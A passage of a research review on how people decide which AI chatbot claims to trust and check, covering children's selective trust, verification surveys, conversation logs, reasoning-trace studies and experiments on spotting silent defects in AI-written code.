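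The four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every condition, even when one had been right three times out of four and the other once. The three-year-olds did so only when one of the women had a perfect record. When one had been right three times and the other never, they chose at random. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds mistrust anyone who makes a single mistake, while four-year-olds track how often people are wrong. The samples were small, with 41 children in the first experiment. The preference for accurate informants seems to last, as Corriveau and colleagues report that children still show it the next day and the next week.

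Accuracy is only one of the cues people use. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* lists studies in which children preferred informants who were older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) adds authority, membership of the child's own group, and direct access to the facts rather than hearsay. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* that three-year-olds preferred a kind informant to a mean one, but children did not understand until age four that what a known liar told them was false.

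Three-year-olds also find it especially hard to doubt what someone tells them aloud. In experiments reported in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an adult told some children the wrong location for a hidden sticker, and they kept looking where she said. When she marked the wrong location with an arrow instead, children soon learned to look in the other one.

Michaelian points out that most of these experiments give children direct evidence of who is unreliable. The children hear someone call a spoon a duck, or an experimenter tells them that a puppet lies. Using that evidence is easier than recognising an unreliable informant without it.

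Selective trust is a way of choosing between informants, but a reader with a chatbot's answer has one informant and perhaps 40 claims. The chatbot's overall record can help them decide whether to use it or how much to check, but not which claim to check first. For that they would need separate records for different kinds of claim, such as prices, quotations and dates.

### What learning from a track record requires

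Judging a source by its track record requires feedback. The children in these experiments already knew what a spoon was, so they could judge each answer immediately. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they find out whether it was right only if they check or if something later goes wrong. Its record looks too good to them because they notice obvious errors but count the ones they miss as correct answers. If a chatbot gets 4% of claims wrong and its user notices a quarter of those errors, it will seem to the user to be right 99% of the time.

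The record also has to be long enough to show which source is more accurate. Pasquini's informants differed so much in accuracy that four objects were enough to tell them apart. But if one chatbot is right 98% of the time and another 90%, both will answer four test questions correctly about 60% of the time, even though the second makes five times as many errors.

Finally, competence has to be stable enough for past answers to predict new ones, and people's knowledge tends to be concentrated in particular fields. Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, told three- and four-year-olds that one woman was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. She then named breeds in pictures, while a second woman said things like "That's a brown dog". Children who remembered which woman was the expert treated her as an expert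 only on dogs. Those shown new dogs preferred her 64% of the time, while those shown unfamiliar artefacts chose her 44% of the time, which is no different from chance.

The children were less forgiving of ignorance. In a second study, one woman made obvious mistakes, such as calling a dog a "Sharpei cat", and children then preferred the other woman on artefacts as well as dogs. Koenig and Jaswal call this a possible "pitchfork effect", the reverse of a halo. How far children think expertise extends may depend on the question, though. Koenig and Jaswal cite earlier experiments in which four-year-olds tended to say that a young "animal expert" would also know how a carburettor works.

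An AI model's competence can vary within a single field. The news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did much worse when a question about the day's news contained a false premise. In Saeed and Razniewski's AI-written encyclopedia, far more of the claims about obscure subjects remained unsettled. So a user who has confirmed a dozen of a chatbot's answers about large companies has learned little about how it handles questions about small ones, or badly worded questions.

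Developers also replace their models every few months, and error rates have been falling, so someone who relies on an old model's record may trust a new one too little. And if adults react to ignorance as the children did, a single silly mistake could make them doubt everything a chatbot says. They might then check more, but they wouldn't be any better at choosing what to check.

### Robots and AI as informants

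Children seem willing to learn from machines, though the results differ between studies. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) generally found no substantial difference in how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust when playing with a person or a humanoid robot. *A race to belief* (2025) cites a study in which younger children, but not older ones, trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites another in which children trusted a robot over a human.

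In *The Minds That Matter*, children also rated robots as better sources of information if the experimenter said the robots had some kind of mental capacity. All this work concerns robots with bodies, and the selective-trust tasks usually ask children to choose between two answers to a simple question, which is a different task from the one adults face when reading long AI answers.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 university students in Poland each read one of three conversations in which an AI assistant recommended exercise for mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in a similar style. One was accurate. Another contained claims that sounded plausible but had no scientific support, such as exercise "detoxifying" the brain. The third contained made-up mechanisms, such as electromagnetic fields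 from muscles that realign neural pathways.

On a seven-point credibility scale, students rated the accurate conversation 5.30 on average, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.36. The last two scores didn't differ significantly. So the students noticed that something was wrong, but they weren't clearly more doubtful of the strongly pseudoscientific claims than of the moderate ones.

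The researchers also measured intellectual humility, defined here as recognising that one's own beliefs about health could be wrong. Humbler students gave lower ratings to the moderately and strongly pseudoscientific conversations (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). This suggests that humility helps people tell accurate conversations from pseudoscientific ones and doesn't just make them sceptical of everything. But the evidence isn't firm. The correlations for the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific conversations did not differ significantly, although the difference was significant when both pseudoscientific groups were combined. Each condition also used only one conversation, so its wording may have affected the result.

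After rating the conversation, about 62% of the students said they thought an AI was involved and 28% thought it was two humans, but both groups had rated it about equally credible (4.11 and 4.18). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that people judge content separately from its source, and that labels identifying AI text offer little protection. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment can show, because the researchers didn't randomly choose half of the students to be told that an AI had written the text, and they asked about authorship only after the ratings. A label that people see before reading could still affect their judgment.

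The study also doesn't show which claims the students doubted, because they rated whole conversations. The moderately pseudoscientific conversation included the claim that exercise could completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. This claim is dangerous for a depressed reader deciding whether to stop treatment, because the decision could depend on it. A low score for the conversation could mean that this claim worried the students or only that "detoxifying the brain" sounded silly to them.

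### Which cues carry over to a chatbot?

Judging whether a source means well is a poor way to spot a chatbot's errors. People are wary of a salesman because he profits if they believe him, whereas a chatbot doesn't profit. Its developer has commercial interests, but most factual errors don't serve those interests. The errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge, bad sources and training that rewards guessing. A reader who looks for a motive to deceive will often find none and become less careful, although the lack of a motive doesn't make the answer more accurate.

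Reputation also works differently for chatbots. Michaelian thinks people stay honest because lying is uncomfortable, takes mental effort and loses them other people's trust. A chatbot has no friendships to lose if it invents a date, and a false sentence takes it no more effort than a true one. The company behind it has a reputation to protect, but one error in one conversation hardly affects that reputation.

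Companies can learn from the mistakes that many users report, which is a kind of collective vigilance. For example, OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users have flagged for mistakes. But users can flag only the errors they notice. If developers concentrate on those, obvious errors may become rare sooner than ones that are hard to notice, and users would then lose some of the warning signs they rely on.

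Direct access to the facts is a more useful cue. Children prefer someone who has seen a thing to someone who has heard about it, and a reader can similarly ask whether a chatbot looked up a price or produced it from memory. A price it looked up can still be wrong, since Google's summaries sometimes contradicted the pages they cited. A written answer gives readers no face or voice to judge, so they are left with its style and how confident it sounds.

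Chatbots remove one obstacle to vigilance. Michaelian notes that close questioning breaks the norms of polite conversation, so people avoid it even when it would expose a lie. People can ask a chatbot where each number came from without worrying about offending it. The reply comes from the same model, so it isn't independent evidence, but it may point to a document the reader can open.

### Does vigilance lead people to the claims that matter?

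If source cues mostly apply to a whole answer, readers have to rely on content to choose between its claims. This suggests a simple argument that vigilance won't take them to the right ones:

1. Vigilance towards content reacts to claims that clash with what the reader already believes.
2. A load-bearing claim need not clash with anything the reader believes.
3. So vigilance alone doesn't direct checks to load-bearing claims.

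The first premise fits Mercier's account and the Polish students' ratings, but it is incomplete because people also evaluate arguments. Sperber and colleagues suggest that reasoning evolved largely so that speakers could persuade wary listeners and listeners could judge the reasons they hear. Evaluating arguments is closer to what targeting requires, since a reader who asks why the chatbot prefers lift A will find that the recommendation depends on the service prices.

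But readers are more likely to ask why when they dislike a conclusion. Sperber and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people seek and interpret information in ways that favour what they already think. About 60% of the students in the health study said they preferred sources that confirm their beliefs. If the charity already wanted lift A, it has little reason to examine the argument for that choice.

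The charity's case establishes the second premise. The charity has no idea what a service plan should cost, so a price of £3,000 a year doesn't conflict with anything it believes. Such cases are probably common, because people often ask chatbots for information they lack.

A load-bearing claim that overturns a plan will often be surprising, but one that supports the plan may not be. Suppose the charity expects lift A to be cheaper to maintain than lift B, whose plan costs £4,000. If the chatbot says that A's plan costs £6,000, the charity will be surprised and may well look it up. If the chatbot says £3,000 when the true price is £6,000, nothing will seem wrong. The price is load-bearing in both cases. Vigilance therefore protects people much better from errors that would lead them to abandon a good plan than from errors that support a bad one.

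The theory itself raises a stronger objection to this conclusion. If people are more vigilant about more relevant claims, they should be most vigilant about the claims that other conclusions depend on, because a great deal follows if those are false. The experiment with "Patrick is a good father" seems to support this, because people stopped accepting statements automatically when they would have learned something from knowing the statements were false.

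But the researchers told participants in that experiment which statements were false. The result shows that people make better use of a correction when it matters to them, not that they can detect an error without one. Someone who doesn't know the market won't notice that a service price of £3,000 is wrong, however much they care about the price.

High stakes could still lead people to check a claim that looks fine, and this may be the best hope for targeting. But they have to realise that the decision depends on that particular claim. High stakes alone may only make them more careful in general, and they can direct the extra care at the wrong sentences. A charity that has worked out that its choice between the lifts depends on a £1,000 difference in service costs has a reason to confirm both prices, even if neither looks suspicious.

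## Which AI claims do people choose to check?

It is hard to tell whether people check the claims their decisions depend on, because most of the evidence is self-reported.

### What people say they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey by the polling company YouGov of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Almost all said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, and hardly any said they always did. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and got very different answers.

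| How often people say they verify | Warren and colleagues | Ryser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.4% (14 people) | 38% |
| Sometimes | 94.7% | 51% |
| Never | 3.9% (39 people) | 11% |

The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. The US survey asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking something up online, reviewing the AI's sources or talking to an expert. The totals make most sense if "always" meant always taking all seven steps and "never" meant taking none. Someone who opens every source but never asks a friend would then be in the middle group, along with someone whose only check was comparing two chatbots once. Ryser and colleagues asked about verification in general, so people could call themselves thorough without saying what they did.

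The samples differ too. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, email and LinkedIn. Of their respondents, 82% already knew that chatbots make things up, and the survey showed them an example. This awareness could easily raise the share who claim they always check, but it should also lower the share who never check, which was higher than in the US. The wording explains why both shares were higher.

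There are other reasons to doubt the 38%. Some people who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, in which only 27% of German users said they verified AI content.

When YouGov asked why people double-checked, 38.9% said the subject was important or high-stakes. More people wanted to be accurate for their own sake (58.5%) or before passing the information on (52.2%). Respondents could choose several reasons, and about three in five still didn't choose high stakes, though worrying about misleading someone else is also a concern about consequences. In the German-speaking study, a quarter of respondents described checking according to what could go wrong. One was more likely to check an answer if an error would have a greater impact, if they had less knowledge to judge it with, or if it seemed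 illogical. These factors are close to those in the formula for the value of a check, but they leave out the time and effort that checking takes.

Others said they relied on suspicion. One checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, and another followed "my gut instinct". On a five-point scale, the Americans' average agreement with "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" was 3.12, close to the midpoint.

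### How far to trust these answers

Researchers disagree about how well such statements predict behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own use of AI and their habits of thought, then did a science task with a chatbot. Their ratings of their AI use were unrelated to their final scores (a correlation of 0.01 among 116 students). How they worked with the chatbot was more informative. But Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, found that people who scored higher on a 13-item questionnaire about critical thinking with AI verified more often and in more varied ways, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The questionnaire covers verification specifically, which may be why it predicted more.

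Even people who describe their habits accurately can't report errors they never noticed. In the US survey, 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answers from a chatbot in the past 30 days. That group may include people who received no errors as well as people who didn't notice them.

Reviewing the AI's sources was also among the steps Americans most often said they took. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which observed people using several chatbots, found click rates on sources below 25% for every chatbot.

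### What conversation logs show

Logs avoid the problem of self-reports because they record what people typed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to release them for research. A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the AI had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had responded to it. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

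The share of chatbot claims that people check could be higher or lower than the study's figure of a little over a quarter, because the logs don't record clicks on links or visits to other websites. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a deadline for a grant application, and they look it up on the funder's website. If the date is right and they carry on chatting, the study counts them as accepting the answer. If it is wrong and they say so, the study counts them as disputing it. If they never come back to the chat, the study leaves them out, because it includes only answers that the user replied to.

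However, many of the replies in the 28.7% involve little checking. Someone who types "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same model, and someone who disputes a claim may be relying on memory. The sorting was also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels for requests and 92% of those for disputes, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes were missed by the model that sorted the replies.

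The logs are more useful for comparing conversations. From 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth with the most questioning, in which users queried or disputed at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. The difference could reflect the stakes, but a simpler explanation is that some errors are easier to notice. A programmer whose code crashes learns immediately that the answer was wrong, while a writer gets no error message for a flawed paragraph.

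People were also more likely to dispute an answer if they had just disputed the previous one (34.6%, compared with 10.1% after accepting it). About three quarters of this gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. So most of the gap exists because some conversations contain more disputes than others, and only the remaining quarter or so could come from one dispute leading to another.

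Features of the answer, such as expressions of uncertainty or mentions of research, poorly predicted how the user would reply. They scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were better predictors but still weak, scoring 0.592.

The study's main limitation as evidence about targeting is that it treats each answer as a whole. If an answer contains 13 claims and the user replies "Are you sure?", the log often won't show which of them caused the doubt.

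Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index*, a study of 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude in January 2026, also covers only what happens in the chat. Anthropic found that users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it had produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. But people can test an app by running it, and the conversation won't show this unless they mention the result.

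### Which claims make readers suspicious?

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched how 12 daily users of AI chose between claims as they read, before designing a tool to help people deal with doubtful text. Each participant read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by a small open model on subjects that most people recognise but few know in detail. Participants highlighted anything that seemed uncertain, explained why and said what they might do about it.

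Exact dates, names, numbers and titles often made readers suspicious, and some expected AI models to invent precise details. Vague passages, passages packed with facts, and apparent contradictions also raised doubts. One reader asked why something was described as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968.

Participants proposed different responses to different kinds of doubt. For exact details, they usually chose a web search, which one participant said "would be faster". For vague passages, they tended to ask the same model to explain a term, add background or spell out its reasoning. If a whole section seemed doubtful, they rarely wanted to check each claim. They would instead ask the model to rewrite or summarise the section, try another model, or give up on it. They often put off doubts that would take a lot of work to resolve or didn't seem to matter much.

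Researchers observed the highlighting, but these responses are only what people said they might do. Being told to look for uncertain passages probably also made them more suspicious than usual.

Preferring to check exact claims can be sensible. A date takes a minute to look up, and the result usually settles whether it is right. It is much harder to check whether a battle "changed the course of the war". But decisions can also depend on vague claims, which people usually check only weakly. Suppose the chatbot tells the charity that the two service plans offer "comparable cover", which has to be true for the £1,000 saving to be real. The charity asks what "comparable" means and gets a clear paragraph about inspections and call-outs. It now understands the claim better but has no more evidence that it is true, since nobody has looked at either contract. The question would still be worth asking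 if the answer included something specific, such as "both plans include parts", and the charity then looked that up.

### Researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, studied behaviour closer to ordinary use. They watched 16 academic researchers spend half an hour using chatbots for tasks the researchers had already planned to do. The participants knew the study was about looking for information but not that it was about verification.

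Many checks began when an answer clashed with something the researcher already knew, as the theory of epistemic vigilance would predict. Others began when a summary didn't sound like the original paper or contained a bold statement without a reference. As a result, researchers often checked least where they most needed to. They checked parts of summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking.

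Participants also considered which claims mattered. One researcher noticed that a summary named the wrong AI model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, and let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing". The same researcher did check where the paper's data came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset. In effect, the researcher decided what to check by whether the claim was load-bearing. Six of the 16 participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further.

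Six researchers also postponed checking until they needed the information, for example for a paper or thesis. This saves effort, since people never use much of what they read. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, and some decisions have to be made before it. One participant was looking for papers but didn't want systematic reviews, which summarise other studies. The AI tool wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review, so the participant discarded it. Postponed checking would probably miss this kind of error, because people rarely return to papers they have discarded.

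Confirming a claim sometimes made people less careful. One participant confirmed a quotation that had looked doubtful, then accepted the next two without checking them. If most quotations are right, confirming one gives little information about the others.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, and thinking aloud reveals only part of what they did. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that most quick decisions not to check went unspoken. The recorded reasons are therefore mostly those behind deliberate choices.

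### Checking an answer against its own source

People who decide to check often turn to a search engine. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants used verification tactics in more tasks when they used both web search and a chatbot, possibly because they checked one against the other. Such a check is less useful if both draw on the same information.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, asked 20 people at a university to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Participants commonly said they would check anything with real consequences before acting on it, in many cases with the same search engines they believed had supplied the answer. Some wrongly assumed that Copilot relied on Google. It searches with Microsoft's Bing, but both search engines can lead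 to the same pages.

Whether this matters depends on where the error came from. If the chatbot misread a good page, anyone who finds and reads that page can discover the mistake. If the page is out of date, finding it again only makes the error look confirmed. A search may also return another AI summary. In a pilot for the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers gave participants a button that opened a search engine without AI summaries, but participants ignored it and went to Google.

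Opening a cited page isn't always enough either. One of the Copilot users asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a cited website reliable because it linked to the NHS, Britain's health service. The site taught people how to talk to someone in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the user began to wonder about Copilot's answer but still thought it was correct because it sounded logical.

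Some people check an answer by comparing chatbots. One of the academics was reassured when Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave much the same answer as another tool. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a university student who also treated agreement between AI tools as a check. Students in that study strongly endorsed verification but reported less progress in judging an answer's accuracy. In the US survey, the two least common steps were comparing chatbots and asking the AI how confident it was.

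Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they share sources. Suppose the first chatbot's price for lift A's service plan has a 3% chance of being wrong, and a second chatbot confirms a correct price 95% of the time. If the second would repeat a wrong price only 10% of the time, its agreement lowers the chance of an error to 0.3%. If both tend to use the same outdated page, the second might repeat a wrong price 80% of the time, and its agreement lowers the chance of an error only to 2.5%. The charity sees the same answer in both cases, so it needs to ask where each price came from. If both came from the same page, it should ring the manufacturer.

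### Stakes, suspicion and ease

Much of this evidence fits a pattern in which people decide whether to check an answer at all based on the stakes, then choose which of its claims to check based on how suspicious they look and how easy they are to check. The charity would check its chatbot's answer because a lift is expensive, but it would look up the date that looked odd and skip the service price, because confirming the price takes a phone call.

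The evidence that people check more when the stakes are higher comes mainly from what they say. Americans, German speakers and Copilot users all mention stakes, and several academics said they would check a claim before putting it in a paper. The logs show that people question AI output more on some topics than others, but they don't record what anyone stood to lose. Researchers have observed people checking claims because they were suspicious, but the evidence that people prefer to check claims that are easy to look up comes mostly from what 12 people said they would do.

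The division is also too simple. Some of Ryser's respondents used suspicion to decide whether to check an answer at all, and the academic who ignored the wrong model name but checked the dataset used stakes to choose between claims in the same answer.

The pattern may partly reflect how the studies were designed. The surveys asked about answers in general, so they couldn't show how people choose between claims. Mei and colleagues gave their readers no decision that depended on any of the claims, so the readers had little basis for choosing what to check besides how suspicious a claim seemed and how easy it was to check. The academics had their own goals, and some did consider which claims in an answer mattered. People may be able to target the claims that matter when they know exactly what they need from an answer, though a handful of incidents can't establish that.

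None of these studies separately varied how important a claim is, how suspicious it looks and how easy it is to check, so they can't show which factor people go by when the three would lead them to different claims. A proper test would give people a real decision and an AI answer in which some of the claims the decision depends on look odd and others look ordinary, with some of each easy to look up and some hard.

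## Can people tell what a conclusion rests on, and do their checks reach the error?

To check the claims that matter, a reader has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on, then test them in a way that would reveal an error. Many AI models write step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which seems to help with the first task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in such a text influenced later ones.

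### Following a model's reasoning

The researchers first had to establish which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They gave 15 school maths problems to two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and treated each sentence of the reasoning as one step. To find out whether step 4 influenced step 7, for example, they deleted step 4, kept steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and had the model write step 7 again. They switched off the randomness in the model's word choice, so any change in step 7 had to come from the deletion. If the new step 7 meant something different, step 4 had influenced it. Another AI model judged this by rating how similar the old and new sentences were, from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only the clear cases, which were rated either 2 or lower, or 8 or higher.

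Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a problem, the model's reasoning up to a "target step", and four earlier steps to choose from. Only one of the four changed the target step when removed. As a hint, participants saw how the target step would begin after that removal.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in total. The target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

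- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about understanding the components of the problem

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model started a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". B looks right because it contains the 60 metres, but deleting it probably made little difference, since the model could still read the length in the original problem.

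Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a science background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. Pooling their answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time. Which model produced the reasoning made more difference than anything about the reader. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen's, slightly worse than guessing.

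However, influence on the model is different from logical support for a conclusion. "Let me break this down" doesn't support any conclusion. James's weekly total follows from three numbers, and step B states all three. Someone who picked B got the question wrong but may have understood what the answer of 540 metres rests on.

A reasoning step can also support an answer without influencing it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely a model was to give each possible answer after every step of its reasoning. The final answer often became fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps left its probability unchanged. One of those later steps could therefore contain a sound proof of the answer without having affected it.

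The experiment by Levy and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to read a model's reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer, but it is only indirect evidence about whether people can find the claims a conclusion depends on. The charity choosing a lift needs to see that lift B would be the better choice if A's service price were wrong. It can work that out from the answer alone, without knowing which sentence influenced the chatbot.

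### Finding the premises of an argument

Research on ordinary texts is more relevant to that task. Von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *How to improve argumentation comprehension in university students*, asked 53 psychology students to identify the parts of short arguments. They used a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which they illustrate with an argument about eggs:

- The *claim* is that people should not eat eggs.
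- The *datum*, or reason, is that eggs contain a lot of cholesterol.
- The *warrant* connects the reason to the claim. Here it is that a lot of cholesterol is unhealthy.
- The *backing* supports the warrant, in this case by saying that cholesterol may lead to heart disease.
- The *rebuttal* says when the argument might not hold. Eggs may not raise the risk for everyone.

The chatbot's case for lift A fits the same scheme. The claim is that A is cheaper to run, the reason is the difference in service prices, and the warrant is the unstated assumption that both plans cover the same repairs.

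The students read summaries of psychology research, averaging about 90 words, and matched each part of the text to a label from a list with definitions. Before any training, they labelled rebuttals correctly 89% of the time, claims and data 62%, and warrants only 35%. Picking labels at random would get about one in five right in an argument with all five parts. On these five-part arguments, students got 68% right when the text opened with the claim and 52% when it opened with the reason.

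These scores may understate what the students understood, since someone can follow an argument and still mix up "warrant" and "backing". But the task was easier than real reading in one respect, because the texts stated their warrants. Everyday arguments often leave them out, so the charity would have to think of its warrant without help.

Von der Mühlen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with more realistic arguments, in which university students identified only 30% of the key parts. They often mistook a piece of evidence, an uncontroversial remark or even a counter-argument for the main claim. Readers who make that mistake are likely to check the support for the wrong claim.

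Half of the psychology students then had about an hour of training, with videos, practice and feedback, while the others practised speed reading. Straight afterwards, the trained group correctly labelled 64% of warrants, the assumptions that connect a reason to a conclusion, compared with 41% in the other group. The training didn't clearly improve their labelling of claims or reasons, and students with good grades benefited most. Four weeks later, the researchers found no remaining effect. People can learn to look for these assumptions, but one session doesn't seem to be enough for the improvement to last.

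### Do readers notice errors in main points more often?

Readers who can't label the parts of an argument might still look harder at the important sentences. A direct test would put the same kind of error into a claim the conclusion depends on and into an incidental claim, then compare how often people find each. Baker and Anderson (1981) came fairly close to this in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, using printed facts about history.

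Their 90 undergraduates read passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and could go back within a paragraph. In one passage, a single changed word made a paragraph's main point contradict the rest of the paragraph. In another, a changed word created a contradiction in a detail, and a third had no contradiction. For example, one paragraph said that early Moslem society was very wealthy, then described its trade routes and successful industries. In the version with a false main point, the first sentence referred to poverty instead. The version with a false detail said that all industries were privately owned and then that the government owned the textile industry.

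After the reading, the researchers showed the students the paragraphs again, told them that some contained contradictions and asked them to find the sentence at fault. The students found 66% of the contradictions in main points and 62% of those in details, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of those who found one, just under two thirds said they had noticed it the first time, so about 40% of readers spotted either kind as they read. Warning half of the students in advance to look for contradictions made no difference.

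The similar scores are surprising because the false main point should have been easier to catch. It clashed with nearly every other sentence in its paragraph, while the false detail clashed with just one. Students may have given both sentences the same attention because they thought both were important. Of those who found the false detail, 41% said it concerned a main idea. Baker and Anderson also suggest that students expecting a test might read everything with equal care.

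The results were different in a follow-up with 36 students at another university. These students had to explain what was wrong, and 79% correctly explained the contradiction in the main point, compared with 59% for the detail. This suggests some advantage for main points, but the sample was small. Around seven in ten also reported a contradiction in paragraphs that had none, often because the text conflicted with something they believed about history. They were drawn to claims that looked suspicious, as a reader is to the odd date in the charity's answer.

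A load-bearing claim also isn't always the main point. For someone writing about state-owned industry, it would be the detail. The students had no decision to make, so they had little reason to treat one sentence as more important than another. Careful reading can also expose a contradiction, but if a wrong service price appears only once, the reader has nothing in the text to check it against.

Readers easily miss even contradictions. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* reports that many people overlooked them in brief paragraphs. When asked to recall the text later, they often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. The proposed explanation is that they trusted too much in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), readers were explicitly told to look for contradictions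 between neighbouring sentences, yet some still believed they had understood texts that contained them. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of three paragraphs than at the end of one, and the wording of the sentences also mattered.

Both findings are bad news for someone reading a long AI answer. Suppose the charity's chatbot gives A's service price as £3,000 in a table and £6,000 two paragraphs later. A reader who has already concluded that A is cheaper might assume the second figure covers two years.

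### Checking code that looks right

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people's checks from the decision to look further through to the repair. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed visibly in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before finishing.

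The participants had several advantages over an ordinary reader of AI output. A written brief listed everything the code had to do, so they didn't have to work out what mattered from scratch. They could try the code on their own examples in seconds. The instructions also said the automatic tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, the code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the brief might not reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A diagnostic check would be to enter a £20 charge and a £20 refund for the same member, which would give a total of £20 instead of zero. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code.

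One participant did nothing on their last task, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluation, beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the tests alone |
| Evaluation of a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 found and fixed the defect by other routes |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
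| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| A successful fix | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but didn't fix it |

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects (39%), including two they fixed by other routes. They made no extra check in only six of the 43 failures, so a reminder to verify could have helped with at most 14% of them. In another 28, almost two thirds, the participant did check something, but the check couldn't reveal the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't see what it meant.

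The generic checks included rerunning an existing example and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant saw the tests pass and "assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. By contrast, one participant found an error by asking which requirement nobody had tested yet. They noticed that the example in the brief never mixed capital and small letters, although the code was supposed to treat them as the same. When they tried mixing them, the code failed.

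Participants resolved 26 of the 40 defects (65%) when they examined a risk specific to the task, and only two of the 31 (6%) when they did not. In the formula for the value of a check, *d* is the chance that the check reveals an error. These figures suggest that *d* depends greatly on what people choose to examine, but they probably exaggerate the effect. Someone who became suspicious of the refund rule while reading the code would then test refunds, so some of the success is due to reading the code. The researchers also had to infer what participants were examining from their messages and test runs, which don't show what participants considered silently. Two researchers who labelled the same sample of this material agreed 75% of the time.

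The success rate also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that was meant to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable and 6.1 on the refunds, so haste doesn't explain the failures on the timetable. With a different set of defects, the overall figure of 39% could easily have been much higher or lower.

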